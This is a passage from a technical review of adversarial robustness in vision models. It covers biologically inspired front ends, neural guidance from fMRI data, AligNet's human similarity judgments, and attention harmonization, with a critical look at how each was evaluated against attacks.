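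An invented example with three layers shows the effect. The picture is of a dog, and an attack has badly fooled layer C.

| | Score for "dog" | Score for "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 8.7 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −1 |

Averaging the scores gives "frog", the same answer as layer C. CrossMax gives "dog", because layer C's extreme score no longer counts for more than the other two layers' scores.

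Without adversarial training, the design reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each result came from three networks combined, tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. The best scores on the public leaderboard were 73.7% and 42.7%, respectively. The design's CIFAR-10 result has a standard error of about 4 percentage points because it was measured on only 128 test images.

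When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network by optimising a picture towards a class, recognisable parts of objects in that class appeared in the picture. They hypothesised that a model will be robust if the changes that fool it usually make sense to people. If so, human-like features would make models both more robust and easier to interpret.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr soon reported that they had broken the defence, but their first results were wrong because a bug had let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug. The corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), added results from a second group that had been testing the defence at the same time. The researchers trained single networks with the published code and attacked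 100 test pictures at 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Best attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Two features of the design had masked the gradients. The random changes to the picture made the loss vary sharply between nearly identical inputs, so a single gradient was of little use to an attacker. CrossMax also hid the direction in which an attack should move. The researchers used existing techniques to get around both problems. They averaged over the randomness and computed their attacks on a version of the network with a simpler voting rule. The resulting pictures also fooled the original network.

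They also showed that the original evaluation could have detected the problem. They altered the network so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the pictures, so its failures on the unaltered defence were not good evidence of robustness.

The defence still helps slightly, since ordinary networks fall to about 0% accuracy at this limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's highest scores, 78% and 51%, came from versions with added adversarial training. They did not release those versions, so their accuracy under the new attacks is unknown.

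The result is more damaging to the hypothesis about interpretability. The network was easy to fool even though its gradients resembled the objects they pointed towards and people could recognise some of the successful adversarial changes. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable gradients with low robustness. Many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but such gradients do not guarantee robustness. The ideas may still be useful for visualising what a network has learned or for generating images, where nobody is trying to cause an error.

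### What this means for biological front ends

These designs contain two of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Saturated units produce vanishing gradients, while the noise in VOneNet and the simulated eye movements in *Ensemble everything everywhere* introduce randomness. Researchers chose these mechanisms because brains have them, but they would make gradient attacks harder even if they did nothing for robustness. Testing a network with a biological front end therefore requires a more careful attack than testing an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues write that arguments from human vision can help researchers think of a defence but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

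They go further and list biologically inspired visual processing among the ideas that have not worked. That judgment is fair for claims to match or beat adversarial training, but too harsh for the V1 front end and R-Blur, which gave partial protection against a fairly strong attack.

The same caution applies to newer models. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes three models that simulate the electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. After training with random noise, their accuracy was 75.7%, 69.9% and 79.4% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, and 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0% under PGD. PGD repeats a similar step several times, so with the same limit it should reduce accuracy at least as much as the one-step attack. Two of the three models were clearly more accurate under PGD, which suggests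 that it was not using the gradients properly. The high scores need to be confirmed with an attack built for these models.

Gains on corrupted pictures are easier to trust because gradient masking cannot exaggerate them, but they are modest. R-Blur raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures by 5.4 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 9.8. VOneNet gained 1.2 points on corrupted pictures and lost 3.9 on clean ones. The network trained with adversarial noise and stylized pictures, which has no model of the eye or brain, gained 13.8 points and lost 1.5.

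## Training on brain recordings and on human judgments of similarity

Simulated front ends such as VOneNet copy only the parts of the visual system that neuroscientists understand well enough to build. Neuroscientists have good models of the retina and V1, but no comparable model of how later visual areas recognise objects. Without one, researchers can still measure how a brain or a person responds to a set of pictures, then train an ordinary network to organise the pictures in the same way.

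So far, training on brain recordings has made networks harder to attack, and training on human judgments of similarity has made them more accurate on unfamiliar pictures. But the two lines of work used very different tests, which may explain the different results better than the training data does.

### Matching similarities as well as labels

A class label tells a network little about how the classes relate to each other. If a picture shows a lizard, "fern" and "dog" are equally wrong answers, although people see a lizard and a dog as more alike because both are animals. Representational alignment is the degree to which a network's internal similarities between pictures match those measured in human behaviour or in brains. A simple way to increase it is to add a penalty to the usual loss:

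$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j}\left(S_{ij} - H_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and S_ij is the similarity between the network's internal activations for pictures i and j. H_ij is the similarity between the same two pictures in the human data. In a brain recording, two pictures are similar if they produce similar patterns of activity. The weight λ determines how much matching the human data counts relative to classification.

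An invented example with three pictures shows what the penalty does.

| Pair of pictures | Similarity for people | Network at first | Network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At first, the network groups the lizard with the fern, perhaps because both are green. The sum of squared differences is (0.3 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.1)² + 0² = 0.41. Training moves the lizard towards the dog and away from the fern, which reduces the sum to 0.02. The classification loss may hardly change, because the network can name all three pictures correctly under either arrangement. The penalty therefore gives the network information that the labels do not contain.

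### Brain recordings from mice, macaques and people

The first studies trained networks with recordings from animals. In 2019, Li, Brendel and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of mice. In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, which handles a late stage of object recognition. Both groups reported that their networks became more robust to adversarial attacks.

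In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used human brain recordings to test whether matching later stages of vision improves a network's robustness more than matching earlier ones. The ventral visual stream is a series of brain areas that process what a person is looking at. Neuroscientists think that each successive area represents an object in a way that is less affected by changes in position or lighting. If this stability makes human vision robust, a network trained to match a later area should be harder to fool than one trained to match an earlier area.

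The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The main results are based on one person, who looked at 9,841 photographs of everyday scenes, most of them three times. Shao and colleagues used the responses of seven regions: V1, V2, V4, and four later ones, LO, VO, PHC and TO.

Training a classifier takes far more photographs than one person can view in a scanner. For each region, the researchers therefore trained a small network, the neural predictor, to predict the brain's response to a picture. They then froze the predictor and used it to supply responses to pictures that the person had never seen. The classifier, a ResNet-18, learned with this loss:

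$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell\left(f_t(z_i),\, y_i\right) + \alpha\,\left\lVert f_n(z_i) - g(x_i)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here z_i is the network's internal representation of picture x_i. One output layer, f_t, predicts the label y_i from z_i, and another, f_n, predicts the brain response g(x_i) supplied by the neural predictor. The weight α balances the two tasks.

This loss trains the network to predict the response to each picture, instead of comparing pairs of pictures. It still affects similarities, because the layer f_n is linear and can predict different responses to two pictures only if their internal representations already differ.

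After training, the researchers removed f_n. An attacker therefore faces an ordinary ResNet-18 with no added noise or simulated neurons.

### More robustness from later areas

Shao and colleagues trained one network for each brain region to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet classes, chosen to resemble the scenes shown in the scanner. They attacked the networks with PGD at a range of ℓ∞ limits. In their example, changing each pixel value by at most 0.015 (about 4/255) made an unguided network classify a llama as a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence.

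All seven guided networks were more robust to adversarial attacks than the unguided one. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped about equally, V4 helped more, LO, VO and PHC helped more than V4, and TO helped most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. It was also the same on CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller.

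The size of the gain is harder to judge, because the main results show each network's accuracy under attack as a share of its own accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose one network scores 80% on clean pictures and 40% under attack, while another scores 60% and 36%. The second gets fewer attacked pictures right but has the higher normalised score, 0.6 against 0.5. In a talk on *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) put the largest increase in accuracy at 22%, but the slide does not specify whether this figure is normalised. The ranking of the regions is therefore better established than the absolute level of protection. The study also had no adversarially trained network for comparison.

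Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains. Guided networks did better under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. They also did better on adversarial examples made for the unguided network, and those examples do not depend on the guided networks' gradients.

### Random, shuffled and smoothed controls

An extra term in the loss can make a network more robust even if the term's content is meaningless. The term may act as regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Shao and colleagues trained several other networks to test this.

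| Control network | What it learned besides the labels | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Output of an untrained predictor | Any second task helps |
| V1-shuffle and TO-shuffle | Predicted brain responses to the wrong pictures | Noise with brain-like statistics helps |
| Five weight-decay networks | Nothing, but training penalised large weights | Smoothness alone helps |

The random and shuffled networks were about as easy to fool as the unguided one. The shuffled controls are especially informative because they used the same trained predictors as the guided networks. They lacked only the match between picture and response, and the gain disappeared without it.

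Weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, increased robustness. It also made the loss smoother, meaning that the loss changed less when the picture changed slightly. Guidance had the same effect, so the researchers compared networks of similar smoothness. The guided ones were better at resisting adversarial examples transferred from the unguided network. They also made more shape decisions on cue-conflict images, especially when they had learned from later areas. Smoothness therefore does not explain all the effects of guidance. However, the comparison at similar smoothness covered only transferred attacks, so it is unclear how much of the resistance to direct attacks stronger weight decay could match.

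None of these controls used an informative non-brain target, such as another network's features for the same picture, so the benefit might have come from learning from any good description of the picture. The differences between regions are evidence against this explanation, because the V1 predictor also gave a meaningful response to each picture but helped less than the TO predictor.

The evidence that TO ranks first is weaker than the evidence for the general trend. TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers rarely study for object recognition. It also had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, so its advantage may come from better data. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this, and found a similar ranking in three other people. The V1 result is also ambiguous, because fMRI is too slow to separate V1's initial response from later signals that higher areas send back to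 it.

### Testing the human frequency channel

The experiments show that guidance helps but not how. One possible explanation is that it makes networks rely on the human channel, the one-octave band of spatial frequencies that people mainly use to recognise objects. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), co-written by Shao, tested this.

An attack limited to small changes should concentrate them in the frequency bands where the network is most sensitive, so a larger share of the change in one band indicates that the network relies more on that band. The researchers attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and measured how much of each successful change fell in each band. They compared these shares with the networks' robustness, calculated as the area under the curve of accuracy across several attack sizes.

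| Frequency band, in cycles per picture | Correlation between reliance and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 (the coarsest detail) | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 (the finest detail) | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 is almost perfect. If reliance on the human channel caused the robustness, training a network to use that channel should make it robust without brain data.

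The researchers did this with phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of each wave in a picture but shifts the waves to random positions. This destroys any outlines or objects that those waves carried. The researchers scrambled every frequency outside the human channel, so that only that channel contained useful structure. They altered 30% of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and trained five networks from scratch in each condition. The networks came to rely more on the human channel, as intended.

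The researchers also tested the networks against PGD attacks at seven perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks biased towards the human channel were less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger bias reduced robustness more. Networks biased towards both the human channel and the coarsest detail were less robust too, although guidance had increased their reliance on both bands.

Training towards coarse detail alone did no harm and sometimes helped a little, but not enough to explain the effect of guidance. In a comparison with closely matched training, two networks biased towards coarse detail shifted their reliance towards it about two and four times as far as the guided networks did. One was no more robust than any guided network, and the other only matched the network guided by LO. Filtering the pictures, which is closer to the blurring in infant-like training, gave no advantage.

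Scrambling only the human channel during training reduced robustness, so the channel's information is somewhat useful. Scrambling only the coarsest detail reduced robustness more.

The researchers also compared how similar 1,000 pictures were to one another in each network and in brain areas V1, V4 and TO. Most of the frequency-biased networks matched the brain hardly better than ordinary networks did, while networks guided by those brain areas came much closer. The researchers' explanation is that frequency training teaches a network where to look but not what information to extract.

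This test altered only the training pictures. In the brain, different neurons respond most strongly to different frequencies, and a network with similar built-in structure might behave differently. The paper cites earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network improved robustness, but such a layer also changes the gradients an attacker uses. The results still rule out a simple causal explanation for the 0.98 correlation. Reliance on the human channel is more likely a side effect of learning brain-like representations than the source of their robustness.

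### The geometry of categories

Another explanation concerns how the brain arranges categories. Pictures of dogs, for example, produce a cloud of points in a network's internal space, or in the space of brain responses. Neuroscientists call this a category manifold. If the clouds for different categories are compact and a flat boundary can separate them, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its point into the wrong cloud.

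Shao's group tested this idea in a 2025 revision of the original paper, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. They found that the clouds become smaller and easier to separate along the ventral stream. Guided networks can inherit these properties, which predict how much robustness the networks gain. They then used a looser method, manifold guidance, in which the network learns from the brain's category clouds without having to match the response to each picture. This was enough to reproduce the general pattern of larger robustness gains from later areas.

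This evidence is stronger than the frequency correlation because it includes an intervention. However, it reproduces the pattern only qualitatively, and the category clouds still come from a brain. If only their compactness and separation matter, engineers might be able to train for those properties directly, without a scanner. Brain data would then be useful for showing which arrangement to aim for.

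### Learning from odd-one-out choices

Researchers can also measure similarity using human judgments. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one that fits least well. Someone who chooses the fern from a lizard, a dog and a fern has judged the lizard and the dog to be the most similar pair. People don't have to rate similarity numerically, and their combined choices across many triplets show how they organise objects.

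Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such choices to fine-tune existing vision models, a method they called AligNet. They argued that these models are good at fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but poor at broad ones. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background.

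The human data came from THINGS, a collection of odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, with one picture of each. This is too few pictures to retrain a large model. As in neural guidance, the researchers first built a model that could stand in for people. They took SigLIP, a large model trained on pictures and text, and learned a transformation of its internal representation of each picture:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

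The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the representation so that its similarities predict human choices. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that the model keeps the fine distinctions it already makes.

The transformed model, called the teacher, learned from estimated probabilities of each human choice instead of only the choices, so it should be uncertain about triplets that divide people. It correctly predicted 61.7% of held-out choices. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits even an ideal model to about 66.7%.

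CIFAR-10H applies a similar idea to class labels by recording how often people chose each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a picture. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, a network can train on those proportions instead of on "cat" alone. This teaches the network which pictures are ambiguous, but little about how two clear pictures of different classes relate to each other.

### From the teacher to the fine-tuned models

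With the teacher in place, Muttenthaler and colleagues no longer needed a person to judge every triplet. They used it to group ImageNet pictures into broad clusters, then drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher estimated how likely each picture was to be the odd one out. The researchers then fine-tuned other models, the students, to give the same probabilities:

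$$L = \sum_{p \in \{ij,\, ik,\, jk\}} T_p \log\frac{T_p}{Q_p}$$

The sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. T_p is the teacher's probability that pair p is the most similar, and Q_p is the student's. Each model's probabilities come from a softmax, which turns similarities into positive numbers that add up to one. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values.

The lizard, dog and fern can illustrate this loss too, with the human similarities from the earlier table as the teacher's and the network's as the student's. The softmax first divides every similarity by a setting called the temperature, which is 0.2 here.

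| Most similar pair | Teacher | Student at first | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Dog and fern | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The student first picks the dog as the odd one out with fairly high confidence, and its loss is 1.38. After training, it picks the fern and its loss is 0.03. The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities, so the student does not have to reproduce the teacher's exact values.

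### Agreement with people

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, some from a single category, and some tested the boundary between two classes. The students included image classifiers, models trained without labels, and models trained with text. The table gives the percentage of choices on which the models agreed with most people.

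| Kind of triplet | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Same category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on broad categories, where the weakest original model was barely better than guessing. The aligned models scored higher than the people because they learned an average over many people, while each person has individual preferences and sometimes disagrees with the majority. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the models understand the categories better.

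Their uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad triplets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment to between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. Scale and language training had not produced the same result. Two older Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better unaligned vision models and clearly worse than the aligned ones.

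### Accuracy on few, shifted and unusual pictures

A model's agreement with people is useful to an engineer only if it improves something else. To test whether it does, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its representations.

With only one labelled picture per class, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest reported gain was on a dataset of pets, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original value. Alignment may help by arranging broad categories better, because it is hard to tell from a single example which of its features matter. If a lizard is the only example of "animal", a model that places lizards near plants will wrongly apply the label to plants. Alignment did not help in the other eight combinations, so human-like similarities are not always the best ones for a task.

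The researchers also used BREEDS, a set of four tests in which the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same class. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Alignment improved every type of model on all four tests, and the ordinary image classifier gained the most.

The last test used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify but people find easier. Every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers describe the gains as comparable to those from the best methods designed for unfamiliar data.

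The pictures in ImageNet-A are often called natural adversarial examples, but nobody altered them to fool a particular model, so the result resembles corruption robustness more than robust accuracy. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* reported its claim that aligned models are more robust. The main results support this claim for unusual photographs and shifted data, but they include no PGD or AutoAttack test.

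The method also gives little reason to expect resistance to attacks. The students learned to arrange unaltered pictures as the teacher did, and a network could do this using non-robust features. An attacker could then move a picture of a lizard back among the ferns with a change too small to see. This argument is not conclusive, because brain guidance also used unaltered pictures and did improve robustness, so resistance to attacks needs to be tested.

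### Why more alignment is not always better

AligNet changed the alignment of a few models, while Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 existing vision models. They found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with humans and few-shot learning, in which the least and most aligned models both learned better from a few examples than those in the middle. The highly aligned models were also more robust to natural adversarial images and to shifts in the data.

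The researchers had predicted the U-shape from information theory. As a simplified example of how such a curve can arise, suppose a model and a person answer a series of yes-or-no questions about similarity, with each answer equally common. If they agree half the time, the model's answers provide no information about the person's. If they agree 90% of the time, each of the model's answers provides about 0.53 bits. If they agree 10% of the time, each provides the same amount, because the reversed answers would match the person's 90% of the time. The information is therefore lowest at 50% agreement and rises as agreement moves toward either 0% or 100%.

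Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with humans is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from little data and coping with change. A model that already performs well without being human-like might therefore get worse if training makes it only partly human-like. Comparing existing models cannot show whether this happens, because the models also differ in other ways. AligNet provides better evidence that alignment can cause a gain, because it made individual models more human-like and usually improved them.

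### Brain data, human judgments and the tests still needed

The evidence for adversarial robustness is stronger for training on brain recordings than for training on human similarity judgments. Shao and colleagues used optimised attacks, and the random and shuffled controls show that the gain depends on matching each picture with its own brain response. Weight decay does not reproduce all the effects of guidance from brain recordings, so plain regularisation does not fully explain them.

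The evidence for better accuracy with few examples and on unfamiliar pictures is stronger for human judgments than for brain recordings, but the control for this result is weaker. AligNet's teacher started as a large, capable model, and a smaller model can improve by learning from a larger one even without human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues did compare an aligned model with a similar unaligned one, and when the two disagreed, every participant sided more often with the aligned model. This shows that the human data made the model more human-like. But the accuracy results in the main text compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot separate the effect of the human judgments from that of the strong teacher.

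The methods differ in more than the type of human data. Neural guidance trained a small network on 50 classes and had it reproduce brain responses to individual pictures, while AligNet fine-tuned large models to match only the relations between pictures. To find out whether a network learns different things from brain recordings and similarity judgments, researchers would have to train the same network on each and run the same tests on both versions. The aligned models are public, so anyone could get a partial answer with much less work by attacking them with AutoAttack.

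## Making a model's attention and explanations resemble people's

Brain recordings and similarity judgments describe a picture as a whole, so they don't indicate which part of it a network should use. Researchers can collect that information by asking people which parts of an object help them recognise it or by recording where they look. Training a network on these data usually makes its heat maps look more sensible to people, but few experiments have directly tested whether the maps also show what the network uses.

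### Neural harmonization

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) took its human data from two games. In ClickMe, a person marks the parts of a picture that seem important, and a network classifies the object from those parts alone. In Clicktionary, a second person names the object instead. The importance map for a picture shows the share of players who marked each pixel. ClickMe supplied maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, and Clicktionary supplied more reliable maps for another 200.

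The researchers made the networks' maps from the input gradient, which measures how much a class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. They compared 84 networks with people on a scale where 100% means that a network's maps match human maps as well as people's maps match one another. The closest network reached 38%, and the most accurate one reached 22%. Half the networks did no better than a single average human map used for every picture, so part of any score may reflect only attention to the middle of the image.

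The researchers then trained networks with a loss that they called the neural harmonizer:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z\left(P_i(g)\right)^{+} - z\left(P_i(\phi)\right)^{+}\right\rVert_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. P_i produces the i-th of N increasingly coarse copies of a map, so the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. L_class is the usual classification loss, and the last term penalises large weights.

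An invented picture of a monkey with four regions shows how the comparison works.

| Region | Human map | Human map, rescaled | Network at first | Network at first, rescaled | Network after training | Network after training, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 1.57 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.63 |
| Body | 0.4 | 0.14 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 1.63 | 2 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

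The distance between the rescaled maps falls from 2.27 to 0.16. The network's values are much larger than the human ones throughout, but this doesn't matter after rescaling. The comparison includes only the most important regions.

Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, showed similar improvements, while a third, EfficientNetB0, agreed much more with the maps but was hardly more accurate. Training on human data therefore did not reduce accuracy in these models, but it is less certain that the human data caused the accuracy gains, because the main experiments did not include training on mismatched maps. The researchers checked that their training recipe without human maps matched published accuracy for ResNet-50 and VGG16, but they describe no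 such check for the transformer.

The new maps are clearly more plausible. They are also faithful in a limited sense, because an input gradient measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes in the input. Training the gradient therefore changes the network itself, not just the map. But the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes, such as removing the background.

Fel and colleagues ran another experiment that does test larger changes. They showed 199 people pictures in which noise hid everything except the object's most important pixels, as ranked by the Clicktionary maps. The visible share ranged from 1% to 100% of the object's pixels. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although the network had not been trained to do this.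 An ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently. This is good evidence that harmonization changed which features the network could use. It is not a full test of faithfulness, because the visible pixels came from human maps, not the network's own.

### Attacks on harmonized networks

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) used PGD to search for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would fool a network on each of 1,000 pictures. The average was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, which was 14% less accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on the harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. An attack on a picture of a monkey, for example, distorted only its face.

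Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks are less dangerous because they affect the features people use, so people are more likely to notice them or be misled too. But PGD follows the input gradient, which harmonization had trained to match the human maps, so the attacks would tend to change the monkey's face even if the network had other weaknesses. Each search also used only three PGD steps, so a longer attack might succeed with a smaller change. AutoAttack would be a better test, especially its gradient-free Square Attack.

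### Fine-tuning a transformer's attention

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and uses attention weights to decide how much information each patch takes from the others. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted these weights in the ViT-B/16 model so that its attention resembled people's. The human data were maps for 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, based on mouse movements and clicks that approximate where people look.

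The loss had two equally weighted parts. One penalised differences between the human map and the model's attention map, which combines the attention weights from all 12 layers. The other penalised any change in the model's final representation of the picture. Training could change only the attention parameters, about a third of the model's total.

To check whether the content of the maps mattered, Knights trained a control model on the same maps, shuffled so that each photograph had a different photograph's map. The model trained on the correct maps matched human attention better than both the control and the original model on all five measures. The table shows three more specific habits. The first two rows give the difference in attention density between the two kinds of object, and a lower number in the last row means more concentrated attention.

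| Habit | People | Original model | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over other objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The correct maps made the model more like people on every row, but usually only slightly. They closed about a seventh of the gap between the model and people in the preference for people and animals, and the shuffled maps produced half of that change. The clearest result is for object size, where the original model preferred large objects and the tuned one preferred small ones, as people do.

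The tuned model was about as accurate as the original. On ImageNet, the Bayes factor was 222, meaning the results were 222 times as probable if the models were equally accurate as if they differed. It was 243 on ImageNet-C and 89 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. These are strong results, but this kind of Bayes factor depends heavily on the number of pictures. Even an exact tie on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures would give a factor of only a few hundred.

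The training was also designed to preserve accuracy. The loss kept the final representation close to the original, and the layer that turns it into a class was frozen. The equal accuracy therefore makes the claim about interpretability harder to assess. If the attention map can change while the answers stay the same, the model may now reach those answers from different parts of the picture, or the map may never have had much to do with them. Knights argues that the reversed preference for object size shows a real change in the model's representations, but that reversal is itself measured on the attention map.

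The study's results indicate that the model's attention maps became more plausible and its accuracy did not change, including on corrupted pictures. They show no gain in robustness. The study did not test faithfulness or resistance to adversarial attacks.

The same approach failed on ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights concludes that transformers are uniquely suited to this kind of training because their attention weights are separate from the rest of the network. But Fel and colleagues had used a different loss to make ResNet-50 both more human-like and more accurate. Since Knights's training moved the network further from the human maps it was meant to match, the optimisation probably failed, and the result is weak evidence about what convolutional networks can learn.

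### Gradients that look like objects

An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise when displayed as a picture. An adversarially trained network's gradient often shows recognisable parts of the object, and changing the picture along the gradient towards another class adds features that people associate with that class. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture, so they are not unique to adversarial training. In both cases, the readable gradients were a by-product of making the network robust.

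Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks to have readable gradients, without showing them any attacked pictures, and then measured robustness. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\right)\right)$$

where f_c is the network's score for class c, and g_c(x) is the direction in which its gradient ought to point. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, whatever their lengths, so the loss does not directly reward small gradients.

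Nobody knows the correct directions, so the researchers tried several substitutes. The simplest points from the current picture to an arbitrary training picture of class c. The most successful uses a diffusion model that can generate pictures of a given class. For cats, for example, the researchers take the direction that makes a noisy picture look more like a photograph of a cat and subtract the direction that makes it look more like a photograph of anything, which leaves what is specific to cats.

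The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, ℓ2 | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | ViT, clean | ViT, ℓ2 | ViT, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
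| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |

Training the gradients made ResNet-18 much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 15 percentage points, and adversarial training was better against the attack it was designed for. The new method compares more favourably on transformers, partly because adversarial training works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on so few pictures. Increasing λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust. Adding the new loss to adversarial training improved robustness by a few points.

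The experiment shows that changing a model's gradients can make it more robust, but not that the gradients have to be human-like. The training used no human judgments, and pointing the gradient at a single arbitrary picture raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from zero to 47%. A useful control would be to train a model to have gradients that are equally consistent but meaningless to people. The *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence had readable gradients but little robustness, so readable gradients alone don't make a model robust.

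### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation in which neither property causes the other. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, called the manifold. Some small changes to a photograph produce another realistic picture (on-manifold changes), and most of the rest only add something like static (off-manifold changes). They prove that, for small random noise, a network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient points mostly along the manifold.

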